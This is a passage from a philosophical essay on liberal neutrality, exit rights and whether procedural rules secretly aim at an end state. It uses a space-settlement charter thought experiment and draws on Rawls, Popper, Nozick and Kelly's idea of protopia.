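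Liberals seem to be in a more awkward position, since they claim to be neutral about the good life. Suppose the delegates add to both charters a clause that gives every settler the right to leave any community. One community has 1,000 members, who all vowed to stay for life. Once the clause is in force, its population shrinks by 2 per cent a year, and after fifty years 364 people are left. A defender of the community might say that the delegates were never neutral, because their clause favoured people who like to move around.

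This objection depends on confusing two kinds of neutrality. A law is neutral in its effects if it leaves every way of life as easy to follow and as popular as before. It is neutral in its justification if lawmakers can defend it without claiming that one way of life is better than another. Hardly any law could be neutral in its effects. Even omitting the clause would not be neutral, because the community would survive but members who had changed their minds would be trapped. Most liberals promise only neutrality of justification, and the delegates can meet that standard by arguing that people who disagree about how to live should not be able to imprison one another. The community's decline is then a foreseeable effect of the law but not part of the argument for it.

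A critic can object that the delegates still decided that a person's option to leave matters more than the option to make an unbreakable vow. Someone who values a vow precisely because it is irrevocable will not find this neutral. The liberal's best answer uses John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. People who come to regret a vow will want a way out, and those who don't regret it can stay. But even those who stay can no longer bind themselves completely, so this answer reduces the disagreement without removing it.

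So the liberal does rely on a moral view, roughly that people should be able to revise their own lives. This view is about how to treat people, not where society should end up. Settlers who have the right to leave might all become monks, or farmers, or go home to Earth. The critic has shown that a value guides the choice of options, but would need a further argument to show that this value aims at a particular outcome.

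### What followers intend

Taken most literally, the accusation is that people who claim to have no destination in fact intend one. Kelly's protopia isn't an end state, although his wording seems to support the accusation. Big Think describes protopia as "a direction, not a destiny", but Kelly calls it "our destination" in *Slouching towards Protopia*. He defines it there as a state that is better today than it was yesterday, though perhaps only a little. A society can meet that definition at any level of well-being and must keep improving to go on meeting it.

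Portmore mentions a more general argument, that everyone who acts intentionally has some aim. He adds that the aim may be simply to perform the act, as when someone runs just to run. Similarly, the delegates may hold a fair vote because they want the vote to be fair. Even if everyone who follows a procedure has an aim in this sense, it doesn't follow that they have an end state in mind for humanity.

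Barrett and Schmidt describe two kinds of patient reformer who might support the same law. One pictures an ideal society and treats it as a distant target. The other has no such picture and tries to make institutions "better at getting better", for instance by encouraging experiments. Both might vote for a trial settlement, the first as a step towards common ownership of space and the second to find out what works.

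An observer may find it hard to tell piecemeal reform from utopian engineering. Even Popper seems to have misjudged the Soviet case. While writing his two books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the later Soviet programme, with its central plans and its attempt to create a new kind of person, seems to fit his description of utopian engineering in every respect.

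One way to find out what people intend by a procedure is to ask whether they would still support it if they expected a different outcome. Suppose a delegate supports the provisional rule and expects her successors to adopt charter B when it ends. She then learns that they will almost certainly adopt A, but learns nothing new about how fairly or carefully they will decide. If she now wants to abolish the rule and impose B at once, she was using the rule to get B. If she still supports the rule, she probably cares about the procedure, or trusts her successors' judgement more than her own.

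The test is fair only if both outcomes are tolerable. Nearly everyone would abandon a procedure on learning that it would end in mass murder, but this shows only that they reject some outcomes. They would still accept a vast number of others. A follower of Nozick who would ban voluntary sales to prevent a famine, but not to prevent inequality, has set a limit on the procedure without choosing an end state.

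Supporters of the same rule can also give different answers. One delegate may support the provisional rule because she hopes it will lead to B, another because he wants nobody ever to settle space, and a third because she thinks later people have a right to decide. It makes no sense to ask which of these aims belongs to the rule itself. While neither charter has enough support to pass, all three will vote the same way, so their votes won't show which aim each of them has. Once A has a majority, the first two have a reason to keep renewing the rule, while the third has a reason to let the new majority choose.
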